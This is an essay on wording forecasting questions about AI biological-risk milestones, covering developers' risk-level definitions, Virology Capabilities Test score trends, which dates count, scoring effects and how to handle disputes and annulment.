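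Activated safeguards are the weakest evidence about a model, because a company can add them early or apply the same protections to all its models. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes companies proactively adding protections when they released Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. That description is accurate, but it doesn't establish whether any of the three models had reached the level in question. Safeguards can still be a reasonable trigger if the forecast is about company policy. FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027* gives a 78% chance of a qualifying event by that date and relies on Anthropic's risk reports to document the activation of safeguards. That 78% is not the chance that Anthropic will find a dangerous capability.

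Some resolvers have counted a model even though its developer hadn't confirmed that it had the capability. The Manifold market on a "dangerously ASL-3" model resolved yes because of Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the underlying capability.

### Anthropic's level 4

Anthropic has changed the terms it uses to classify risk at least twice. Its 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and put off defining ASL-4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic later backed away from a promise about when it would define the next level. By October 2024 it had separate capability levels for CBRN weapons. *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, a Manifold market based on a Metaculus question, reproduces the definitions of CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A CBRN-3 model can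 significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use such weapons. A CBRN-4 model can substantially boost "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams, for example through novel weapons design, much faster work or far lower technical barriers.

The Metaculus question *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asks about "CBRN risk level 4". It opened on 25 June 2025 and closes on 1 January 2036. The estimate, from only three forecasters, is 16 October 2027.

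Anthropic's system cards now use two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Reaching CB-1 doesn't resolve the question, because CB-1 corresponds to the old CBRN-3.

If Anthropic reported that a model had reached CB-2, there would be a good case for resolving the question. Like CBRN-4 before it, CB-2 is the next level above help with known weapons, and the CBRN-4 definition gives novel weapons design as its first example. Anthropic would also have no reason to report a level it had stopped using, so a resolver who insisted on the old name might wait until 2036 for a report that never came.

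However, neither level strictly implies the other. CBRN-4 measures the benefit to a state programme with its own experts, while CB-2 is defined by novel weapons. A model that helped a less skilled group design a new weapon could meet CB-2 but not CBRN-4, if it added little to what a state's experts could already do. Conversely, a model that greatly accelerated a state's work on a known biological agent could meet CBRN-4 but not CB-2. So could a model that helped only with nuclear weapons, which the new levels don't cover.

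On balance, a report that a model has reached CB-2 should satisfy the question unless Anthropic says that the model falls short of the old CBRN-4. This is uncertain enough that Metaculus should publish a ruling before Anthropic makes such a report, while nobody knows whom the ruling will favour.

The word "reached" could matter even more than the change of name. Read literally, the question should stay open if Anthropic says only that it can't rule out CB-2. The timing supports this reading. The question opened a month after Anthropic had used "cannot rule out" for Claude Opus 4, so its writers probably knew about that statement when they chose "reached or surpassed". If Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-4 protections, that wouldn't be enough either, since its policy also linked ASL-4 to skill in AI research.

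### Wording that survives a new framework

A question needs more than the company's latest category name. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) asks when OpenAI will report High and Critical on "Biological and Chemical", the name in the 2025 framework. In November 2025, four months after OpenAI had begun treating a model as High, the expected date for High was still April 2026. The only forecaster may have forgotten the question or may have believed that "treated as" didn't mean "achieved". The category name may also change. The *Frontier Governance Framework* brings back CBRN as a category, with Tiers 2 and 3 worded almost exactly like High and Critical. OpenAI now uses both frameworks, so someone searching for "High on CBRN" would find the level in one document and the category in the other.

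Quoting the developer's definition better protects the question against later changes to it. Mowshowitz could keep using the 2023 definitions in his Manifold market on OpenAI's thresholds because he decides himself whether a model meets them. A question about what a company reports also needs a rule for what counts if the definition is replaced, since the company may stop reporting against the old one.

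Another Manifold market, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3 qualifies because of*, has no successor rule. People bet on whether the first such model will qualify through misuse risks or autonomy risks under version 1.0 of Anthropic's levels. After Anthropic reorganised its policy, the market's creator had to choose the closest new thresholds and announce them in a comment. His choice was sensible, but people had already placed their bets. If Anthropic announces a policy that prevents disclosure, stops developing AI or closes, the market resolves as not applicable after six months. That clause is useful, but it doesn't cover a company that quietly stops reporting.

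For a question about biological weapons, the wording could be:

> This question resolves as yes if, by the deadline, the developer states in a system card, risk report or safety framework that one of its models, without safeguards, meets this definition: "[full definition, with the version and date of the framework]". If the developer replaces the level, the successor is the lowest new level that is at least as demanding as the quoted definition for biological weapons. Changes of name, and changes that affect only other kinds of weapon, do not matter. The resolver names the successor within 30 days of the new framework's publication. If no level qualifies, or the developer publishes no classification for a new leading model within six months of its release, the question resolves as not applicable. A statement that the developer treats a model as having reached the level [counts / does not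 count]. Saying that it cannot rule out the level does not count by itself, and neither does activating safeguards.

The clause names the types of document because they serve different purposes. Anthropic, for example, now also publishes risk reports that weigh a model's capabilities together with the protections around it. A low overall risk in such a report doesn't mean the model is below the level.

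The choice in square brackets depends on the forecast's purpose. If the forecast is meant to show when a company will act, precautionary designations should count, and the OpenAI question would then have resolved as yes in July 2025. If it is meant to show when the capability exists, they shouldn't count. However, a company that has already put the safeguards in place has little reason to pay for the further studies that would turn "treated as reached" into "reached", so a question that accepts only the firmer statement could stay open long after a model had acquired the capability. A question writer who wants to know when the capability exists should therefore add a second trigger that doesn't depend on the developer's statements, such as an independent test result.

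## How far each choice moves the resolution date

Tools, attempts, answer formats and scoring rules affect the resolution date by changing models' scores. As a first estimate, if the best score on a test rises by s percentage points a month, a condition that lowers every model's score by d points delays the milestone by about d/s months. At 1 point a month, forbidding a tool that adds 6 points delays it by six months.

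Suppose the best model scores 54% with a tool and 48% without it, and the milestone is 60%. If scores rise by 1 point a month, the milestone is six months away with the tool and twelve months away without it. Excluding the tool would also cause a six-month delay if the milestone were 70%, because the delay depends only on the tool's effect and the rate of progress. A condition that raises scores, such as counting the best of ten runs, brings the date forward in the same way.

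### How fast VCT scores rise

Estimating s requires scores measured under the same conditions. The difference between SecureBio's 43.8% for o3 and xAI's 61% for Grok 4.1, about seven months later, works out to a rise of 2.5 points a month, but xAI used only the text questions. Comparing OpenAI's own 59% for o3 with SecureBio's 52.0% for GPT-5.5 a year later would make AI appear to be getting worse at virology.

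SecureBio uses identical settings for the models on its public dashboard, so its scores are the best basis for an estimate. Four of its published results cover all 322 questions, apparently in the same answer format.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | Released 16 April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Tested 2–9 April 2026 | 52.0% |
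| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited release 26 June 2026 | About 54% |

If each of these models was roughly the best of its time, the top score rose by about 20 points in 20 months, or 1.0 point a month. But it rose by 1.7 points a month up to o3 and by only 0.7 a month afterwards. Because o3 was a large step, the estimated rate depends heavily on whether the period includes that step.

Random variation in the scores matters much less. If SecureBio averaged ten runs for each model, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Over the 14 months since o3, that changes the rate of improvement by only about 0.1 points a month.

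Extending a straight line from GPT-5.6 Sol gives these dates for a milestone of 60%:

| Rate, in points a month | Under SecureBio's conditions | With a condition that costs 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 1.0 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| 1.7 | October 2026 | January 2027 |

The recent rates seem more plausible than the fastest one. OpenAI's figure of 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is close to the 55.6% that the slowest rate gives for that month and well below the 57.9% that the fastest gives. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI ran the test itself and may have used different conditions.

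Wording moves the resolution date more when progress is slow. In the table, the same 6-point condition delays resolution by less than four months at the fastest rate but almost nine months at the slowest.

At the same rate of 0.7 to 1.0 points a month, we can convert the effects from earlier sections into months. Requiring a confidence bound to clear 50% on the full VCT adds 4.6 points to the score a model needs, which delays resolution by about five to seven months. The 15-point gap between o3's two scores, which came mostly from the answer format, corresponds to 15 to 22 months. Some conditions hardly change the date. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Bio with and without Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and the model scored 68% both times. A criterion for a written test like this can probably leave the scaffold unspecified without moving the date by much more than a month.

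### Why the date moves in jumps

Scores rise in steps, because a new model arrives only every few months. A stricter condition therefore either leaves the resolution date unchanged or moves it to the next release that qualifies.

Suppose a new leading model comes out every four months and scores 4 points more than the last. A condition that lowers scores by 1 point usually won't change the resolution date, because the first model to pass the milestone usually exceeds it by more than a point. About one time in four it doesn't, and the question resolves four months later. The average delay is one month, which matches the formula, but each question is delayed by either zero or four months.

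GPT-5.5 scored exactly 52.0%. If the milestone had been 52%, a test condition that lowered the score by half a point would have made the model miss it. The resolution date would then have moved from early April 2026, when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, to 26 June, when GPT-5.6 Sol had its limited release, unless another model had passed in between. That is a delay of eleven weeks, compared with the two or three the formula predicts. If the milestone had been 50%, the same condition would not have changed the date.

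### Slower progress near the top of a test

The formula also assumes that s stays constant, which can't be true as scores approach 100%. An alternative is to assume that the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each year. Between o3 and GPT-5.5, the odds rose from 0.78 (43.8 to 56.2) to 1.08 (52 to 48), a factor of about 1.4 in a year. If that pace continued, a condition that lowered scores by 5 points would delay a milestone by about 7 months near 50%, a little over 12 months near 80%, and more than two years near 90%.

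The true ceiling may also be lower than 100%. If the VCT's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that always answers correctly will score 95%. A milestone of 96% could then stay open indefinitely.

Saturation is already a problem for older tests. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", so a milestone in the middle of a test's range is safer than one near the top. Another option is an index that combines several tests, such as the Bio Capabilities Index on SecureBio's dashboard, because harder tests can still separate models even when the easier ones no longer do. But an index is harder to interpret than a score on a single test.

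A ceiling effect of this kind doesn't explain the slowdown after o3, because scores were still near the middle of the range and the odds also grew more slowly.

### Six dates for one result

Even if everybody agrees on which model crossed the milestone, the criterion has to specify which event counts: the end of training, the model's announcement, its release, the test, the publication of the result, or any later confirmation by someone else.

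For o3, these events were months apart. OpenAI previewed the model on 20 December 2024, but customers could not use it yet (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). In *Early access for safety testing*, part of the same series of announcements, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to try its next models, so a few outsiders may have had access to o3 before the public did.

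TakeoverBench dates the public release of o3 to 16 April 2025. SecureBio published its VCT results later that month, and the technology news site eWeek had covered them by 26 April. The comparison with the best of five teams of virologists is in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which is dated July, although the Forecasting Research Institute gives o3's performance "as of April 2025".

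| Event that sets the date | "o3 scores 40% on the full VCT" | "o3 matches the best of five teams" |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Not public | Not public |
| Model announced | 20 December 2024 | 20 December 2024 |
| Model released to the public | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Test completed | By late April 2025 | Probably April 2025 |
| Independent result published | Late April 2025 | July 2025 |
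| Result repeated by a second outside body | None known under the same conditions | None known |

The dates for the top-team milestone differ by up to seven months, even though the model and the result are the same. At recent rates of progress, a change in test conditions that moved the score by 5 to 7 points would shift the date by as much. The December date also assumes that the version OpenAI previewed could already do what the April version did, which can't be established from SecureBio's score.

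The end of training is an even worse choice because it may not fall on a single day. In one week of April 2026, SecureBio had access to two successive versions of GPT-5.5 and ran the VCT only on the newer one.

The order of events can also vary. SecureBio tested o3 around the time of its release but GPT-5.5 before its release, so a criterion based on the test date would have resolved before customers had GPT-5.5. The publication date partly reflects the developer's plans, because SecureBio times its reports to match the developer's own. SecureBio also publishes corrections if it later finds mistakes, so the criterion should specify whether a correction can change a date the resolver has already announced.

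Even a release date can be ambiguous. TakeoverBench lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as released on 17 July 2025, but SecureBio had already reported the model's VCT score in an April post. TakeoverBench may have used the date of a later version. A resolver who relied on that date would place the model's release about three months after its score was published.

### Milestones that a model passed before anyone knew

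SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) about fourteen months after the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model known to beat the median virologist on the test.

Forecasters might have been asked in January 2025 when an AI would first beat the median virologist on the VCT. If the question resolves on the model's release date, the answer is February 2024, eleven months before the question opened, and every forecast of a future date is wrong. If it resolves on the date the result was published, the answer is April 2025. Forecasters could have predicted that date, but doing so would have depended more on knowing SecureBio's publication plans than on knowing about AI.

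The case for using the release date is that customers could use the capability from then on, whether or not anybody had measured it. Publication dates also distort the pace of progress. SecureBio published its scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3 together, so by publication date AI passed the median virologist and 94% of the virologists on the same day, even though the two models were released fourteen months apart.

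The publication date is the relevant one for a forecast about when governments and companies will have a warning, because they can only act on results they know about. It also stays fixed, while a resolution date based on a model's release can move earlier if someone tests an older model and it passes. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, is only the first model to pass among those that SecureBio has tested.

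The release date is better for a question about progress, and the publication date is better for a question about warning. In both cases, the question writer should have someone run the test on existing models before the question opens. If a model later turns out to have passed before it opened, annulling the question is fairer than scoring people on a past event.

A release-date rule also needs a waiting period after the deadline. If a question covers models released by the end of 2027, a result from February 2028 could still change the answer from no to yes. Six months should be enough for an established test, since SecureBio had o3's score within weeks of the release and the comparison with the top team took about three months. For a test that isn't finished, the Gemini case suggests allowing well over a year.

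### Which human comparison the date refers to

Raising the standard from the median virologist to the best one delays the resolution date by about two years, more than most choices about tools or attempts would. The early date for Gemini 1.5 Pro applies only if the standard is the median virologist. SecureBio places the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th percentile of virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 81st and o3 at the 94th. The first model to beat every virologist was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which SecureBio had tested by April 2026.

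The top-team milestone compares models with groups of virologists instead of individuals. Surprisingly, o3 matched the best team about a year before any model is known to have beaten every individual. This may be because each virologist answered only a subset of the questions, so an expert with a short, favourable set could score very high by luck. The phrase "better than the best experts" could refer to either milestone.

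Secondhand accounts make this confusion worse. According to the speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, GPT-4o matched the median virologist. eWeek made the stronger claim that models like GPT-4o surpassed most virologists. TakeoverBench scores GPT-4o at 19%, below the experts' average of 22.1%. The speaker's claim and the TakeoverBench score can both be true, because the median comparison uses matched questions and the 19% covers the whole test. But a resolver who searched for the first AI to "beat the experts" could settle on GPT-4o, and so on May 2024, a date that fits neither milestone.

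### What this does to forecasts and scores

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree completely about AI progress. They give these probabilities for when a developer will release the first model that scores 60% on the full VCT with web search:

| Release date | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| January–March 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| April–June 2027 | 20% | 50% |
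| July–September 2027 | 15% | 65% |
| October–December 2027 | 10% | 75% |
| 2028 or later | 25% | 100% |

A forecasting site asks Ana and Ben, "When will an AI score 60% on the VCT?" Ana assumes web search is allowed and the model's release date counts, so her median is the end of June 2027. Ben assumes search is forbidden and the date that counts is when an independent tester publishes the score. If search adds 3 points to the score and scores rise by 1 point a month, the ban adds three months. If publication takes another three months, Ben's median is the end of December 2027. A reader who saw only the two medians would think Ben was more sceptical about AI.

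Suppose the site's question is whether this will happen by 30 September 2027. Ana says 65%. Ben says 30%, because on his reading a model has to meet Ana's conditions by the end of March for the question to resolve as yes. The outcome will depend on the wording if a model first meets Ana's conditions between April and September, because the question would then resolve as yes on her reading and no on his. The probability of that is 35%, the difference between their forecasts.

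If the resolver agrees with Ben, the chance of a yes is only 30% by Ana's own beliefs, so her forecast of 65% has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.65², or about 0.33. Ben's expected score is 0.21, and lower is better. Ana would do better by forecasting 50%, which always scores 0.25. The misreading adds the square of the gap between the two forecasts to her expected score. Here that is 0.35², or about 0.12, while a 10-point gap would add only 0.01.

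A forecaster who thinks the two readings are equally likely should answer 47.5%, halfway between the probabilities under each. Much of the uncertainty in that figure is about which reading the resolver will choose, though it looks like uncertainty about AI.

Questions that ask for a date have the same problem. Parry and colleagues used S-scores, which reward percentiles that are both accurate and informative, to find the most accurate forecasters in their survey about the Active Site trial. A common rule of this type multiplies the size of a miss by the stated percentile if the event comes later than forecast, and by one minus that percentile if it comes earlier. Ana's 75th percentile is the end of December 2027. She would lose 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points if the event came six months after that, and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points if it came six months before. A strict reading of the criterion therefore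 penalizes people who confidently expected an early date more than a lenient reading penalizes people who expected a late one.

Parry and colleagues ranked forecasters on only 12 questions, so one misread criterion could change who counts as a top forecaster.

Wording can't explain every bad forecast, though. The median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey placed the top-team milestone at least five years too late, while the possible dates for o3 span about seven months. Even at the slow rate of 0.7 points a month, a test condition would have to change the score by 42 points to move a date by five years, and o3's entire score was 43.8%. If the announcement date had counted as the resolution date, the milestone would have passed while the survey was still open.

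## Writing the criterion, testing it and settling disputes

A loose version of the question might be:

> When will an AI outperform expert virologists?

On the VCT, this already has three possible answers. A model released in February 2024 beat the median virologist, o3 matched the best of five teams by April 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten every individual expert by April 2026. A writer who wants a question that is still open needs a higher bar, such as 70% on the full test. If scores keep rising by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points a month from GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% in June 2026, a model will reach 70% between October 2027 and May 2028. This bar doesn't compare models with experts, so the question's title shouldn't mention experts.

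The writer also has to decide what the forecast is for. Suppose the aim is to learn when ordinary customers will be able to use such a model. A first draft could be:

> When will a publicly available AI model first score at least 70% on the Virology Capabilities Test?

Forecasting sites have given "publicly available" nearly opposite meanings. In Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), the market's creator counted a model as accessible if outside safety testers could run it. Polymarket's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by July 31 2026* was stricter, counting an open beta but not a closed beta or "any form of private access". SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days before its launch, when the model would have met Manifold's definition but not Polymarket's.

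### Testing the draft on past models

A writer can find such gaps before publication by applying the draft to models whose results are already known. No VCT score reported so far reaches 70%, so this exercise needs a lower threshold, such as 50%.

The writer then reads the draft twice. On the generous reading, any published VCT score counts, and so does any access from outside the company. On the strict reading, the score must cover all 322 questions in the multiple-select format, and an independent tester must have measured it on the exact product customers receive.

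| Model | Published score | Generous reading | Strict reading | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% from OpenAI, 43.8% from SecureBio | Yes | No | Answer format and tester |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61% from xAI | Yes | No | No image questions, no independent score |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% from Anthropic | No | No | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% from SecureBio | Yes | No | Pre-release version, content filter off |
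| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.5% from SecureBio | Yes | No | Pre-release version, filter off, limited release |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% from SpaceXAI | Yes | No | Answer format not stated, no independent score |

The two readings give different results for five of the six models. The question would have resolved by April 2025 under the generous reading but, on these scores, would still be open under the strict one. SecureBio has measured two models above 50%, but it tested both before launch and with the content filter off, so neither result is for the product as sold.

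The same disagreement would affect the real question. Grok 4.6 is 2.6 points short of 70% by its developer's count, so on the generous reading the next Grok could resolve the question within months. Going by SecureBio's scores, it would probably take a year or more.

Near misses are useful test cases too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% on ProtocolQA, where experts scored 79.0%. On a test of finding errors in protocols, Gemini 2.5 Flash came within 1.4 points of the experts, which the report calls "near-expert capability". If a draft criterion requires "expert-level" performance, somebody will cite that phrase to argue that the forecast should resolve yes. Both models fail if the draft instead requires "at least the experts' published score".

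Ideally, a second person applies the draft without discussing it with the writer, who already knows what the words are supposed to mean. This needn't take long. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert forecaster with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully. At that rate, two people could each check six past models in about 80 minutes.

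### The finished criterion

The exercise suggests two changes to the criterion. It should accept a test of the launch candidate, even with the separate content filter off, because independent testers publish such scores. It should also exclude any score whose answer format is unknown. The first change has a drawback, because the filter might block customers from asking some of the questions the model answered in the test.

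> When will an AI model that any customer can use first score at least 70% on the full Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)?
>
> 1. A model counts from the day its developer opens it to the general public, including through an open beta. Access for selected organisations, testers or members of a closed beta does not count. A score from before that day counts if the developer identified the tested version as its launch candidate and opened it to the public within 90 days of the test. The tester may switch off a separate content filter but must not use a version without trained refusals.
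> 2. The model gets no web search, code execution or other tools. The tester may choose the system prompt, which must contain no biology.
> 3. The model makes ten separate attempts at each question, at the highest reasoning effort open to any customer. Each attempt ends after one hour or once it has cost $5 at the developer's public launch prices, whichever comes first. An unfinished attempt counts as wrong.
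> 4. The test consists of all 322 questions as they stood when this forecast question opened, in the multiple-select format, with no credit for partly correct answers. The tester grades the content of each answer, even if it begins with a refusal. The score is the average percentage of correct answers across the ten attempts, rounded to one decimal place.
> 5. A passing score from an organisation other than the developer counts at once. A developer's passing score counts if the developer states the test conditions and a qualified outside tester can use the same version for 90 days after publication. It stops counting if, within those 90 days, an independent organisation publishes a failing score that meets the same conditions and is at least 2 percentage points lower.
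> 6. The resolution date is the day the model opened to the public. The question covers models released by 31 December 2030, and the resolver accepts results until 30 June 2031. If testers have run the test on the leading public models and none has passed, the answer is "after 2030". If a model that was public before this question opened turns out to pass, the resolver annuls the question.
> 7. If SecureBio retires or revises the VCT, the original version remains valid as long as a tester can run it. If some questions leak, the tester leaves them out, as long as at least 200 remain. If nobody has tested the leading public models by the deadline, [named sponsor] pays for a test. If no valid test is possible, the resolver annuls the question.
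> 8. [Named resolver] may not forecast on this question. The resolver publishes a draft decision with reasons, waits 14 days for objections, then publishes a final decision.

Banning tools keeps the result comparable with SecureBio's earlier scores, since each VCT item is normally a single question and answer. A writer who cares more about what customers can do with every feature enabled would allow web search, which the experts also had.

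### Strict, broad and linked questions

The loose question has seven words and the finished one has several hundred. The extra text makes the outcome much clearer, but it takes longer to read, and some forecasters won't read it. A more serious objection is that it also makes the question narrower.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, raised this objection in a dispute with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2022, they compared forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They based the bet on the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test that required developers to publish the model openly before the contest. Yudkowsky called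 this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the forecast resolve as no even if the technical capability existed.

Events in July 2025 supported him. OpenAI announced gold-level performance at the IMO by an unreleased model, which it said had worked under the same time limits as the students and without tools or internet access (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement). Google's result was official, and Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that its research model also scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five of the six problems. Neither result would have counted under a question that required an openly published model.

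The finished VCT criterion could miss capabilities in the same way. A developer might have an internal model that scores 85%, or beginners might achieve a great deal in the laboratory with a model that scores 60%. A repeat of the Active Site trial would measure what beginners can achieve much more directly, and the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues would raise their risk estimates if it found a large benefit from using a model. But the trial would take months and need well over a hundred volunteers, whereas testing one model on the VCT within the criterion's limits would cost at most $16,100 in model fees.

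A broad question avoids excluding a real success. For the VCT, one could be "Will any AI system, by any method, score 70% by the end of 2027?" Forecasters can read it in seconds, but they have to guess which scores the resolver will accept.

Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, for example, was easy to read, but people were trading on it before they knew what it covered. Its creator, Jacob Pfau, allowed "any amount of scaffolding". A trader then asked whether that included further training of the model, and Pfau agreed that limited training was fine. He later proposed that the AI should outperform the community on at least half of Metaculus's questions, and another trader pointed out that this didn't fit a comparison of averages.

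The writer can keep the clarity of the strict version and recover some of the relevance of the broad one by publishing linked questions. One uses the finished criterion, and a few others are copies with one condition changed in each.

| Question | Change from the finished criterion | What the difference in forecasts estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | |
| B | Any model counts, including internal and helpful-only ones, if somebody publishes its score | How long customers wait for a capability that already exists |
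| C | Web search allowed, with logs and with sites that host the test blocked | The effect of search |
| D | Any amount of money or time per attempt | The effect of a larger budget |
| E | Novices answer the questions with the model's help | The gap between a model's skill and its users' |

Changing one condition at a time shows how each condition affects the forecast. If the median forecast is March 2027 for B and December 2027 for A, forecasters expect about nine months of warning before the public gets such a model. Comparing the answers also reveals inconsistencies. Every model that satisfies A also satisfies B, so the probability of B by any given date can't be lower than that of A. This rule doesn't hold for C, because a search can lead a model to a wrong answer.

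The main drawback of asking five questions is the effort of making five forecasts, and tired forecasters may enter the same number in every box. For most purposes, it is enough to ask A, B and whichever other condition matters most for the decision. If a researcher has time for only one question, A is the better choice for a public tournament with prizes, where disputes do more harm. A small group of experts who trust the resolver may learn more from the broad question.

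### When the test can't settle the question

According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Their own system, in which AI agents write the questions, had an estimated rate of 3.9%. That estimate is based on three annulments in a sample of 100, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. All three questions were annulled because data were missing. A US government shutdown had interrupted one source, and the other two did not publish the figures that the questions relied on.

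The questions in this study ran for less than three months, and most concerned politics, economics or law. An AI biology question may stay open for years and depend on a private test with a single owner, so its risk of annulment is probably higher than 8%. The annulment rate also leaves out disputed questions that were still resolved as yes or no. When Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, the agents were not unanimous on 131 (8.7%).

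On their own, the three agents would not have annulled any questions, partly because they accepted search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. An agent like that could easily accept a text-only VCT score from a headline. Anyone who uses AI to resolve questions should make it check each clause of the criteria separately and tell it when to annul.

If nobody runs the test, the simplest remedy is to pay someone to run it, so the finished criterion names a sponsor. The criterion needs no clause for saturation, because a model that saturates the VCT will already have passed the 70% threshold. If a developer stops publishing scores, an independent result is enough. The hardest case is a test that nobody can run any more, because its owner has withdrawn it or most of the questions have leaked. The writer can then fall back on a substitute test, an expert panel, the resolver's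 judgement or annulment.

A substitute test keeps the question objective, but its scores may be on a different scale. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and 64.7% on the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Keeping the 70% threshold for the second test could therefore make the threshold nearly 13 points easier to reach, which at recent rates of progress would happen more than a year earlier. The writer should choose the substitute in advance and set its threshold using the scores of models tested on both.

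An expert panel can weigh evidence that no single test captures, but forecasters are then predicting the panel's judgment rather than the outcome itself. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two when it surveyed its LEAP panel of AI experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030.

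titotal, a blogger, explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with probability 90% if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

The percentage of panellists requires yet another answer, which depends on the scoring rule. If she expects 86% of them to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% otherwise, she should answer 35% under a squared-error penalty, the average of the two figures weighted by the probability of each case. Under an absolute-error penalty, she should answer 20%, the figure for the more likely case. The same belief about AI can therefore lead to answers of 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%. The scenarios took up three and a half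 pages, and at least one skilled forecaster on the panel has acknowledged that he misread the question.

The Institute corrected the report. It had a good reason for involving the panel, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anybody can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. The Institute's researchers argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepts that the criticism concerns only one of 18 questions. He suggests asking experts for their own probability first and then for a forecast of the panel's verdict. Forecasters should also give both answers to a VCT question with a panel as its fallback, because otherwise a low forecast could mean that they expect either slow progress or a sceptical panel.

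Relying on the resolver's judgement is quicker. If nobody ran Pfau's test, his market would resolve to his own probability that an engineer with four months could have made an AI from before 2026 outperform the community. If he settled on 70%, each "yes" share would pay 70% of its full value. This rule avoids treating a missing test as a failure by the AI. One trader who bet "no" thought the feat was possible in principle but was unsure whether anyone would do it. The rule also means that traders are partly forecasting Pfau's opinion. A resolver who uses such a rule should at least not bet on the market, and Pfau promised not to.

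Annulment is the best last resort for questions that count towards forecasters' records. People who did good research get no credit, but nobody loses because a website closed. Some questions resolve to no instead. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos: Coding Arena Debut?* relied on a public leaderboard. If the leaderboard was down when the score was due, the resolver had to wait for the next available reading, and the market would resolve to no after seven days without one. The waiting period is sensible, but resolving to no treats a technical fault as a result for the AI model.

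### Disputes over undefined words

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* uses a question from Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, about whether an AI can "meaningfully improve" the ability of non-experts to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, develop biological or nuclear weapons, or otherwise cause severe harm. A "somewhat better search engine" isn't enough. The criteria explain "meaningfully improve" as making a non-expert "significantly better" at such tasks, but they don't define "significantly better". Before the first deadline, traders gave a 57% chance of a yes by 1 January 2026 and an 87% chance by 2030.

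The market's creator planned to rely on the developers' reports. By the first deadline, Anthropic's "cannot rule out" and OpenAI's precautionary High rating had not settled the question, because traders could read either one as a yes or a no. Independent evidence was also divided. AI clearly helped novices write protocols in the UK AI Security Institute's study, but it did not clearly help novices with laboratory work in Active Site's. Whether AI "meaningfully" helps therefore depends on which task the resolver has in mind.

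The fallback is also vague. The creator would turn to independent reports if the developers' reports seemed untrustworthy, but the criteria don't specify who makes that judgement or on what grounds. The title is narrower than the full question, since it mentions only CBRN risk. OpenAI's "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity might satisfy the full question without providing any evidence about biology.

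A writer could replace "meaningfully" with a measurable result:

> A randomised trial with at least 100 non-experts in each group finds that people with AI complete the preregistered main task at least twice as often as people with only the internet, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 1.

This wording is clear, but it would leave the question unresolved if nobody ran another trial. The original at least lets a resolver consider everything that is known.

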